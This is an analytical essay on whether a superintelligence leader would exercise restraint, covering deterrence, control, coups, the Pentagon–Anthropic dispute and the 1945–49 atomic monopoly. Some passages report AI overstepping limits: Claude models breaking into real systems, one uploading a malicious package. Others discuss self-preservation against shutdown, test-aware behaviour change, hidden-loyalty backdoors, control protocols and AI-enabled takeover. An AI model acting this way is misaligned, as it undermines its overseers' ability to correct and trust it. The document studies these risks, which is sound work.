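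In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq but failed at the task most like a disarming strike, destroying Iraq's mobile missile launchers. Iraq fired about 90 Scud missiles, mostly from these launchers, and a US Air Force survey after the war found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed even one of them. Sensors have improved enormously since then, so a modern air force would probably do better.

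Aschenbrenner's more general reply is that nobody can list what a billion superintelligent scientists might invent. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* accepts that superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon", and quotes a comparison of its sole owner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The conquistadors also had smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies. A commentary from LawAI suggests that if the owner became the only nuclear power, it could demand tribute from other countries or annex large parts of the world, but says it is unclear whether AI could disarm them.

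Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if AI could do anything physics allows, racing for it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such power. This is a problem for advocates of racing, who need superintelligence to be strong enough to dominate China but manageable enough for American institutions to control, though it does not show that such weapons are impossible.

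*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger 2025), an essay for the University of Pennsylvania, argues that there are no perfect strategies in war, because good opponents make themselves unpredictable. If a general tosses a coin to decide which of two roads to guard, even a perfect intelligence will guess right only half the time. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, though it looks like a work of genius, could have failed if the Allies had recognised the plan sooner and cut off the German army in the Ardennes. A superintelligence could have found the plan with the best odds, but it could not have been sure of success.

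These limits protect a rival less than Weisiger suggests. An attacker with enough robots can send an army down both roads. Finding a submarine requires neither predicting a coin toss nor breaking a law of physics. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. But results of that kind usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and an attacker might manage with a good approximation. Winter-Levy agrees with Fearon about deterrence but does not go as far as Geist.

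### A lead of a few months

Even if superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, the leading country would need time to build the necessary satellites and interceptors. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years once a country's lead in AI is large enough. He puts the present American lead over China at about seven months, and an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief puts it at two to three months. With a lead of either size, China would have similar AI long before the United States finished building, and could use it to design countermeasures.

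AI would speed up only the parts of weapons development that it can do. If half of a project's time goes to experiments that AI can't speed up, even an infinitely fast AI researcher could only double the project's speed. Armed forces then have to change their training, plans and supply chains. According to The Cipher Brief, the US military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its AI model. China installs 54% of the world's new industrial robots, so it might put AI to use faster than the United States even if American companies kept inventing it first.

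*Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security in August 2026, starts from a similar distinction between having AGI and gaining power from it. It examines how either Washington or Beijing might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence. Treating AGI as a race with one winner leaves out the possibility that the first to reach it loses influence or that the other side gains it. The United States could reach AGI first and still lose influence, for example, if other countries came to rely on cheaper Chinese systems.

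Theft could shorten the lead further. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in the Perry World House and RAND collection that AI companies are years away from being able to keep out the most capable state hackers. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI in 2023. In the same collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and make better use of them. Aschenbrenner agrees that stealing from American laboratories is easy at present, so he wants the government to secure them. If the government succeeded, the lead would last longer, and other countries would lose one of their main protections.

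These arguments are weaker if AI can rapidly improve itself. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could then be decisive, because the leader could shut down a rival's forces by hacking them, without waiting for factories. A stolen model would also be less useful to a country without the chips to run many copies of it. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could create dangerous periods in which one side's weapons improve before the other can adapt. They expect political and bureaucratic delays to remain but don't claim to know how long those would last.

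### Domination without disarmament

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. The other 184 members of the United Nations would have to rely on allies, on the leading state's restraint, or on being too hard to govern to be worth conquering. Nuclear deterrence could therefore prevent war between the United States and China without stopping either from subduing a smaller neighbour.

Some nuclear powers would be safer than others. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI. The essay compares Russia's position to that of the Soviet Union, which collapsed without a military defeat after a long and expensive arms race. Small nuclear powers would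 be easier to disarm and more dependent on trade.

The leading state could also take what it wanted in small steps. China would not start a nuclear war over one hacked factory, and it might not start one over a hundred more. Covert attacks could slow its economy and military research while the leader pulled further ahead. The leader could then make a series of demands, none of them worth a nuclear war by itself, until China had lost much of its self-rule. The leader would still be taking a risk, because nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke a war.

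Economic pressure would be more effective if the leader's advantage lasted. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines when a temporary lead in technology permanently limits a rival's ability to compete. This could happen if profits from AI paid for more chips and better AI, which brought in more profits. But sanctions have a poor record of forcing nuclear powers to give up things they care about, and a rival can get richer every year while its share of the world economy shrinks.

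Influence campaigns are harder to judge. Fearon doubts that AI could persuade huge majorities to believe whatever its owner wanted, and expects it to spread distrust instead. Weisiger thinks that people who suspected foreign AI propaganda might become more nationalistic and harder to govern. Both may be underestimating AI that talks privately to millions of people for years. Leaders with AI advisers would be harder to manipulate, provided the advisers did not come from the country trying to manipulate them.

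Some of the disagreement about nuclear deterrence should become easier to settle. The United States plans to launch the first of its new radar satellites in 2028, and its navy could test whether they reveal American submarines. Pimpale's argument would look much stronger if interceptors became cheaper than the missiles and decoys they had to stop, and Fearon's would if new weapons still took years to build while China stayed only months behind in AI. But governments will keep the most important results secret. China would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, but might not notice that an American AI had learned to find Chinese submarines in data the US Navy already had.

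## Whether the state's lawful leaders would be in control

A government can keep a promise of restraint only if it controls its superintelligence. The AI might stop obeying people, or it might obey a small group who use it to take over the state. In either case, other countries would face a power that had not made the promise.

### If nobody controls the AI

Katzke and Futerman argue that people who expect superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should worry more than others about losing control of it, because an AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

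Rivals can copy or interfere with a project that improves gradually, so Katzke and Futerman expect a decisive advantage to come from rapid progress, which leaves little time to work on control. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that fast progress has a 60% chance of giving the leading state a decisive advantage and a 30% chance of ending in loss of control. For slow progress, suppose the chances are 10% and 5%. The overall chance of losing control is then 17.5%. But if the leading state does gain a decisive advantage, progress was probably fast, and the chance of losing control rises to about 26% (assuming the two outcomes are independent at each speed). Multiplying the chance of an advantage by the overall chance of keeping control therefore overstates the chance that the state gains an advantage and keeps control.

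The argument is weaker if the advantage comes from a lot of specialised equipment rather than one autonomous AI, because the interceptors and radar satellites that Pimpale imagines could not plot against their owners. However, a country would probably need very capable AI to design them and make them cheaply, so it would still have to control that AI.

Switching off a misbehaving superintelligence might not work. Rendall and colleagues point out that an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays on, so it would have a reason to copy itself elsewhere or persuade people to leave it running, even if it were not conscious and hated no one. They also describe a problem much like the commitment problem between states. People might want to shut an AI down before it became too strong, and an AI that expected this might act first, even if both would rather cooperate.

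### What AI systems did in 2026

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide their actions in these four cases, which exclude an incident that British government testers reported.

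Meta and Google have confirmed that their models, like Anthropic's, entered real companies' systems during tests. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite investigations of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The Claude incidents are weak evidence that an AI would try to seize power. The models were doing security tests and had internet access because of a human mistake. But the incidents matter for relations between states even if no AI ever tries to seize power, because a government could break its promise of restraint without deciding to. If an American military AI broke into a Chinese network by mistake, Chinese officials could not easily tell this from an attack, and American officials might not know what had happened until they read the logs.

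In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples the company had withheld from the public version. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to build superintelligence soon, because limited capability is the one protection that building it is certain to remove.

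### Could engineers keep control?

Engineers have some powers over an AI that no government has over its officials. They can record everything it writes, give it the same test thousands of times and retrain it if they dislike the results. They may also be able to use it without trusting it. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research studied how to get useful work from an AI that might be trying to cause harm. They had GPT-4 write programs, including some with hidden flaws, and used a weaker but more trusted model and a little human checking to catch or repair the flawed ones.

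A developer might extend this approach by having each generation of AI help check the next. According to Harris and Harris, the best-developed plans at the leading companies in early 2025 were similar. Researchers would learn to detect deception by examining a model's internal workings, find ways to remove dangerous tendencies rather than hide them, and then hope that these methods kept working on more powerful successors. Harris and Harris think both detection and removal would need major breakthroughs.

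Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier AI systems can often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour. But they quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that nobody could be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

The argument that leaders would stay in control of the AI is most convincing when it is only slightly more capable than the people and machines checking it. A state that advanced slowly enough to keep that gap small would be more likely to stay in control, but it would also give its rivals more time to catch up.

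### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Even if the AI does exactly what its operators tell it, the state's leaders might not be in lawful control of it. The operators could turn the AI against the leaders, or the leaders could use it to escape the law.

Rulers have always depended on other people. A president who wants to jail the opposition needs police officers to make the arrests. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to remove Gorbachev, but the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal does not always work. In 1989, Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of China's best armies, refused to lead it against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities replaced him, and troops opened fire.

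Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI replaced soldiers and officials. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, along with robots that can do physical work.

One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. In an example from Forethought, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival. Engineers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles what they should do when the two conflict, so they sometimes carry out illegal orders. A leader could ask for this kind of obedience simply to make government faster, without planning a coup, but would later be tempted to use it for one.

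An executive or official might also secretly make an AI system loyal to one person while it appeared to serve the public. If that system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the army might eventually use AI descended from it. Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until a particular trigger appears, though only as demonstrations. Inspectors would find such a loyalty especially hard to detect if the developer's AI was much better than theirs.

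Even if every government office used honest AI, a few people could gain power by keeping the best systems for themselves. They would have advice on strategy, law and propaganda that nobody else could match. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain.

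The most important change may be that refusals would no longer be independent. Suppose that an illegal order needs the cooperation of twenty commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 1%. Real officers influence each other, so the actual chance would be higher. But twenty copies of one AI are likely to make the same decision, which raises the chance to nearly 80%. This similarity can also help prevent illegal orders from being carried out. If engineers can train the AI to refuse them reliably, a plotter can't get around a refusal by looking for a more obedient copy.

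A coup in the leading country could be disastrous for other countries too. Forethought argues that the coup's leaders might take control of the rest of the world and then stay in power indefinitely, because they could replace even their closest human allies with AI. Aschenbrenner relies on courts, legislators and generals to restrain the winner, but they could no longer do so after a coup, and restraint would depend on the character of whoever had seized power.

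This danger would remain even if engineers failed to control AI. A plotter who relied on AI with hidden goals of its own might take over the government and then lose it to the AI.

Much of this is still far off. Forethought accepts that today's systems could not do it, and that the dangers from loyal AI depend on governments and armies handing it important work. Several companies also now have similar AI, so one that tried to seize power would face opponents with comparable tools. A head of state may be more dangerous than a company, because a president already commands the army and could replace reluctant officers a few at a time. If that happened gradually enough, people might never face a clear choice about whether to join a coup.

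The problem is different in China, where the Communist Party already controls the army and the courts. Loyal AI would strengthen the existing government, but it could also free the top leader from depending on other Party officials. Harris and Harris add that if Xi Jinping had superintelligence, he could collect taxes from an automated economy, so he would no longer need most of the population. Foreign governments now look for signs of disagreement in Beijing, but they would then have to judge the intentions of one man.

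### Can a republic contain this much power?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh took up this problem in a 2024 essay on superintelligence and republican constitutions. Republican thinkers try to protect people from arbitrary rule by dividing power, so that each part of a government can stop the others. In *Bounding Power*, Deudney had traced this idea from classical antiquity to the founding of the United States. He argued that people are secure only if they avoid both anarchy, where nobody restrains anyone, and hierarchy, where one ruler restrains everyone else. He concluded that in the nuclear age this requires a world government whose members restrain each other.

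Superintelligence would be harder to divide. According to Rendall and colleagues, Deudney and Singh wrote that it would have powers people have traditionally ascribed to gods. Katzke and Futerman, who cite the same essay, worry that no effective limits on such power may be possible. The best outcome would then be an enlightened despot, which the framers of the American constitution were trying to avoid. Katzke and Futerman also object that a race would force the project to move quickly and in secret, without public input.

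This is a good reason not to let one person control a finished superintelligence, but it does not show that a republic could never contain one. Before the system exists, a state can divide the chips, the model's weights and the authority to use them. Two or three AI systems of similar strength might also check each other, if different people controlled them and the systems did not collude. But dividing power this way conflicts with the case for a monopoly, which rests on the danger of superintelligence having too many holders.

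### AI that puts the law first

The most direct replacement for a soldier who refuses an illegal order is an AI that refuses it. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in important roles, especially in government, should be loyal to their operators only within the law and refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They also propose placing legal duties on the AI systems themselves. Earlier scholars imagined translating a few rules into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that modern AI can read and interpret ordinary statutes.

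Forethought makes a similar recommendation and adds that AI used for research should refuse to help anyone evade security or insert hidden loyalties. Otherwise, people could use a law-abiding AI to build one that would break the law.

If an AI were to follow the law, someone would have to decide what the law is. If the AI accepted the opinion of government lawyers, a president could appoint lawyers who gave convenient opinions. If it waited for a court, it might be useless in an emergency. American judges have often declined to rule on whether a war is legal, so the AI would have had little to guide it in the disputes over the legality of military action in Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2025.

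Law-following AI would also protect Americans much better than foreigners. American law gives citizens many rights against their government, but it leaves a president a lot of freedom to use force abroad. The UN Charter forbids states to attack each other, but American courts generally don't enforce this. Foreigners would still benefit indirectly if AI refused to help a president cancel an election, because the president would still have to answer to voters. In China, where the Party controls the courts, an AI that followed the law would mostly follow the Party.

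A government might not want AI that can refuse its orders, even for good reasons. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a version of this problem in which the company, rather than the law, set the limits.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on February 26.

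On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The government normally reserves the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

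Anthropic argued that people could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, and that the government was punishing it for objecting. The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on an AI that might refuse to work. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained in November that Anthropic did not allow the use of its software for weapons development or battlefield management. The court's opinion describes narrower restrictions. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that voters can remove a president who makes bad decisions about war, but not the head of an AI company.

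The Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled against the designation under one of them. She found that the designation violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of the company. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one.

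Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains the difference. The appeal court accepted that the law in the San Francisco case required a bad motive on the company's part, and that Anthropic had none. But it held that the 2018 law in its own case required only that the Pentagon's fear be reasonable, and that judges should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government's evidence was that Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

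The court's majority wrote that it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It based its decision on the company's ability to build restrictions into Claude that stopped it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. By this reasoning, restrictions that make an AI safe against misuse can also make it a security risk.

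The dispute does not show that the American government rejects all limits on military AI, or that the Pentagon planned to carry out mass surveillance or build autonomous weapons. "Any lawful use" accepts the law as a limit, although it gives little protection where the law is vague or permissive. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Pentagon has accepted limits much like Anthropic's, at least on paper. It may have objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's power to interpret and enforce them.

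The dispute shows that a supplier's refusal is a weak check when the government can use other suppliers. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials were rapidly moving their classified work to other systems. Judge Lin's ruling shows that a court can still rule against the executive over AI. But the appeal court's deference on national security is discouraging, because every case about a national superintelligence project would raise the same concerns. A foreign government would probably conclude that limits set by a company will not restrain Washington for long.

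On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeal court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December, the court had not announced a decision. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

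### Sharing control of a national project

If the government took over AI development, it would no longer have to argue with a supplier, and one of the few outside checks on its actions would be gone. Forethought therefore advises against a single national project unless other risks make it necessary. In *Locked Down*, Leicht wants security measures that divide control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and third parties.

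Giving Congress and the courts access to advanced AI could help them keep up. A congressional committee could use it to examine a secret programme, and a judge could use it to check the government's technical claims. But they would need AI from a different developer than the one whose systems they were inspecting, since an AI with a hidden loyalty might mislead inspectors who relied on it. They would also need the legal power to act on what they learned. Forethought suggests that the military should buy AI from several suppliers and that nobody should command enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would make it harder for anyone to seize control of the armed forces, though they might make the forces slower and harder to coordinate.

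*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) offers a more detailed design. Technical staff would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Either staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Employees could raise safety concerns through a protected channel, in which a representative would argue their case without naming them. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe, and a board of technical experts would have to approve major steps, such as training a new model. Congress would make the board's decisions binding.

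Warnings would have to travel quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The board would also have to act quickly. If effective computing power grew tenfold each year, a rule requiring a report at every doubling would produce one about every three and a half months. If AI progress were ten times faster, a report would be due every eleven days.

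People might also ignore the warnings. Many employees of leading AI companies told Harris and Harris that they did not expect their bosses to act on signs of deception if doing so would delay new capabilities they were under extreme pressure to release. Harris and Harris want a full-time expert on AI control to report directly to the project's leaders and have some authority over development. A national project racing China would face similar pressure, so an expert who could only give advice might achieve little.

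The president could be harder to restrain than the project's managers. In 2025, Trump dismissed members of independent federal boards, and the Supreme Court let him keep two of them out of office while they challenged their dismissals. A president might also dismiss the members of an AI board if they refused something the president badly wanted, even if the law made the board's decisions binding. Congress could make the project's funding depend on the board's approval, but a president with superintelligence might eventually need less money from Congress.

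The nuclear chain of command, which Harris and Harris offer as a model, has the same weakness, because an American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Instructions to a superintelligence are also much harder to check, because someone can ask it for almost anything, whereas nuclear crews mainly need to know where to aim and whether to launch. A useful rule would therefore require several independent officials to approve the most dangerous uses of a superintelligence, including those the president requests.

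Hastings-Woodhouse also wants the project to plan from the start what it would do with a decisive advantage. The plan would have to be non-violent, leave rivals their sovereignty and avoid provoking an attack. She thinks this may be impossible, in which case the project should give up on using such an advantage and put diplomacy first. The board could demand a credible plan before approving each new model. It would have to do so early, because it would have much less to withhold once the superintelligence was finished.

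## How the United States used its atomic monopoly

For just over four years, from July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It dropped two on Japan and none on the Soviet Union, even though the Soviet Union was imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe, blockading West Berlin and working on its own bomb. This is the closest historical precedent for the situation that advocates of racing have in mind. How reassuring it is depends on why American leaders held back and whether an attack would have worked.

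### A small arsenal

At first the United States had very few bombs. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives these totals:

| 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 | 369 |

The historian David Rosenberg gives lower figures: 9 bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Most were not ready to use. In April 1947, when the new Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Truman, the stockpile probably held enough parts for seven bombs, none fully assembled. Assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Until 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them, all from one base in New Mexico. By June 1950 more than 260 bombers could.

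Hardly anyone knew how many atomic bombs the United States had. In a 1949 speech that appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), Senator Brien McMahon complained that only a few officials could say whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. McMahon was the main author of the law that governed the weapons. Stalin may have known more about the stockpile than most of Congress did, because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence figures on how fast the Americans were producing uranium and plutonium.

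American planners did not expect the bomb to win a war by itself. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile 2000) describes a series of plans for war with the Soviet Union. Under the first, code-named Pincher, bombers would fly from Britain, Egypt and India to destroy Soviet war industries while the navy imposed a blockade and the United States mobilised for a possible invasion. Planners working on Crankshaft, a 1948 plan, considered trying to break the Soviet people's will by killing them in large numbers, but decided they did not know enough about whether this would work. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry and kill perhaps 2.7 million people, but might make the survivors more willing to fight.

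So the United States could have done terrible damage to the Soviet Union, but its own planners did not think it could achieve its aims by doing so. That is far short of a decisive strategic advantage. Bostrom rates the American position slightly higher in *Superintelligence*, where he writes that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage in these years, or been in a position to achieve one.

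### The calls for war

Some people wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. The best known was Bertrand Russell, a philosopher who had opposed the First World War and later campaigned against nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued for pressing the Soviet Union to join a world government while only one side had the bomb. Scholars disagree about what he meant. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that he publicly espoused a form of preventive war, while *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* concludes that he wanted only a conditional threat, meant to avoid war. The conditional threat would have alarmed the Soviet government almost as much. Even if it had succeeded without any deaths, it would not have been restraint, because it meant threatening to destroy a country unless it gave up its independence.

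John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, was blunter. According to a recollection in *Life* magazine, he said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

The idea also reached the White House through official channels. In December 1947 a board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that it could strike before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. According to Gentile, they bracketed the relevant paragraphs when they forwarded the report because they regarded such a large change as a political decision. In his covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal described a first strike to stop an atomic attack as "retaliation". Truman did not adopt the proposal, and wrote in his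 memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, had lectured there for years on the advantages of striking first. In 1950 he recommended a preventive war in a newspaper interview, and the air force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him. His removal shows that the government did not want people to think preventive war was its policy. It is weaker evidence that the air force rejected the idea, since nobody had stopped his lectures. A few days before the removal, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and he kept his job for almost another year.

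The fullest official answer came in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (April 1950), a top secret strategy review. It rejected preventive war because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet government surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. A surprise attack would also be "repugnant to many Americans", and enough people abroad would think it unjust that the United States would struggle to build a stable order afterwards. However, *NSC 68* left room for a strike if an attack was already on its way or about to begin. It also noted that the United States was "not prepared to threaten" the use of its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into agreements.

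The review was secret, so its moral argument was not propaganda. But the officials who wrote it were working eight months after the first Soviet test and thought an attack would fail anyway, so they did not have to choose between their principles and an easy victory.

### The offer to give up the bomb

In June 1946 the United States offered to end its monopoly. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had made his representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international agency that would own or control the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, put forward a plan with the steps in the opposite order:

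| | First | Later |
|---|---|---|
| **American plan** | All countries open their mines and plants to the agency, and the great powers give up their vetoes over punishment for cheating | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has |
| **Soviet plan** | All countries ban the bomb, and the United States destroys its stock within three months | Governments agree on inspections and penalties, keeping their vetoes |

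The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to let foreigners inspect its industry and to stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had an arsenal. The Soviet plan called for the United States to destroy its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Stalin also expected the United States and its friends to outvote him, which made the loss of the veto hard to accept. Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. In July, during the talks, the American military exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini. The commission endorsed Baruch's plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet agreement.

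By 1950 the Americans saw a second problem with the order. *NSC 68* points out that giving up atomic weapons would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which had the larger army. The paper therefore calls for limits on conventional forces at the same time. Even if the Soviet Union accepted both, it adds, the United States would have to think very carefully before agreeing.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a better order of steps. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he may have been unwilling to stop it on any terms. The offer is still some evidence of American restraint, because a government determined to dominate the world would not have wanted to risk the Soviet Union accepting it. The evidence would be stronger if Baruch had offered terms that Stalin was likely to accept.

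Aschenbrenner's proposed deal on superintelligence is less generous than Baruch's. Like Baruch's, it asks the rival to give up its programme and accept controls first, but the winner would never give up its own system. A rival might doubt even the promise to share benefits. Bostrom recalls that in 1986 Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, since the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows.

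### Why the United States did not attack

The political scientist George Quester thinks most of the usual explanations are only partly right. He weighed them in *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment that he turned into the book *Preemption, Prevention and Proliferation* (2009).

The shortage of bombs is the most obvious explanation, and for 1946 and 1947 it may be enough. Quester objects that the government could have put more resources into making them. That would have been difficult, because many scientists had gone back to their universities and the reactors that made plutonium were wearing out. Still, a president planning a preventive war would presumably have made it a priority. A country with superintelligence could copy the finished AI onto all its chips, so it could quickly launch an attack that needed only software. But if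 the attack needed the thousands of satellites and interceptors that Pimpale describes, the country would have to wait years for them, as Truman's generals waited for bombs.

The Soviet army was a more lasting obstacle. If the United States had attacked, Soviet troops could have occupied much of Western Europe, so America's allies were in effect hostages. Quester replies that the West chose to remain weak on the ground, partly because it was relying on the bomb. This is a good point about the long run, but it would not have helped a president deciding whether to attack in 1948. Hostages could also restrain a future leader, since China could fire conventional missiles at Taiwan, Japan and South Korea even if it had lost its nuclear weapons. This restraint would disappear if the leader's AI could disable armies as well as nuclear forces.

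Quester also rejects the claim that everyone knew bombing could not force a country to surrender, pointing out that Japan had just surrendered. But Japan was already blockaded and losing badly, and the Soviet Union declared war on it the day before the bombing of Nagasaki. The Soviet Union of 1948 was much larger than Japan and had an undefeated army.

Americans were also tired of war. Their armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, and in January 1946 thousands of soldiers overseas protested that they were not going home fast enough. The Soviet Union had also been an ally until recently. Neither reason for restraint would apply well to a United States that controlled superintelligence. A war fought mostly by machines would not require millions of tired citizens, and few Americans think of China as a recent ally.

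Nobody knew how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, talked about twenty years, while many scientists expected about five. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month. The United States may have put off the unpleasant decision of how to use its monopoly until it was too late, because it thought it had several more years.

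Uncertainty of this kind could make a future leader either more patient or less. A president who thought China was several years behind might wait, as Truman did. But the American lead in AI is now a few months, compared with 49 months between the first American and Soviet atomic tests. A leader who could see the lead was about to end might feel they had to act before it did. In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988), Trachtenberg examines this fear among American officials in the late 1940s and early 1950s. He argues that they took the shifting nuclear balance very seriously, and that thinking about preventive war was more common and more respectable than later generations remembered. Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) also follows the question of preventive war to 1955, six years after the monopoly ended.

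### Conscience and the nuclear taboo

Quester's own explanation is mainly moral. Americans believed that whoever starts a war is in the wrong, and they saw themselves as people who fight only when attacked. Most officials therefore dismissed preventive war without much discussion. He adds that Truman would have had to arrange events to make the Soviet Union look like the aggressor.

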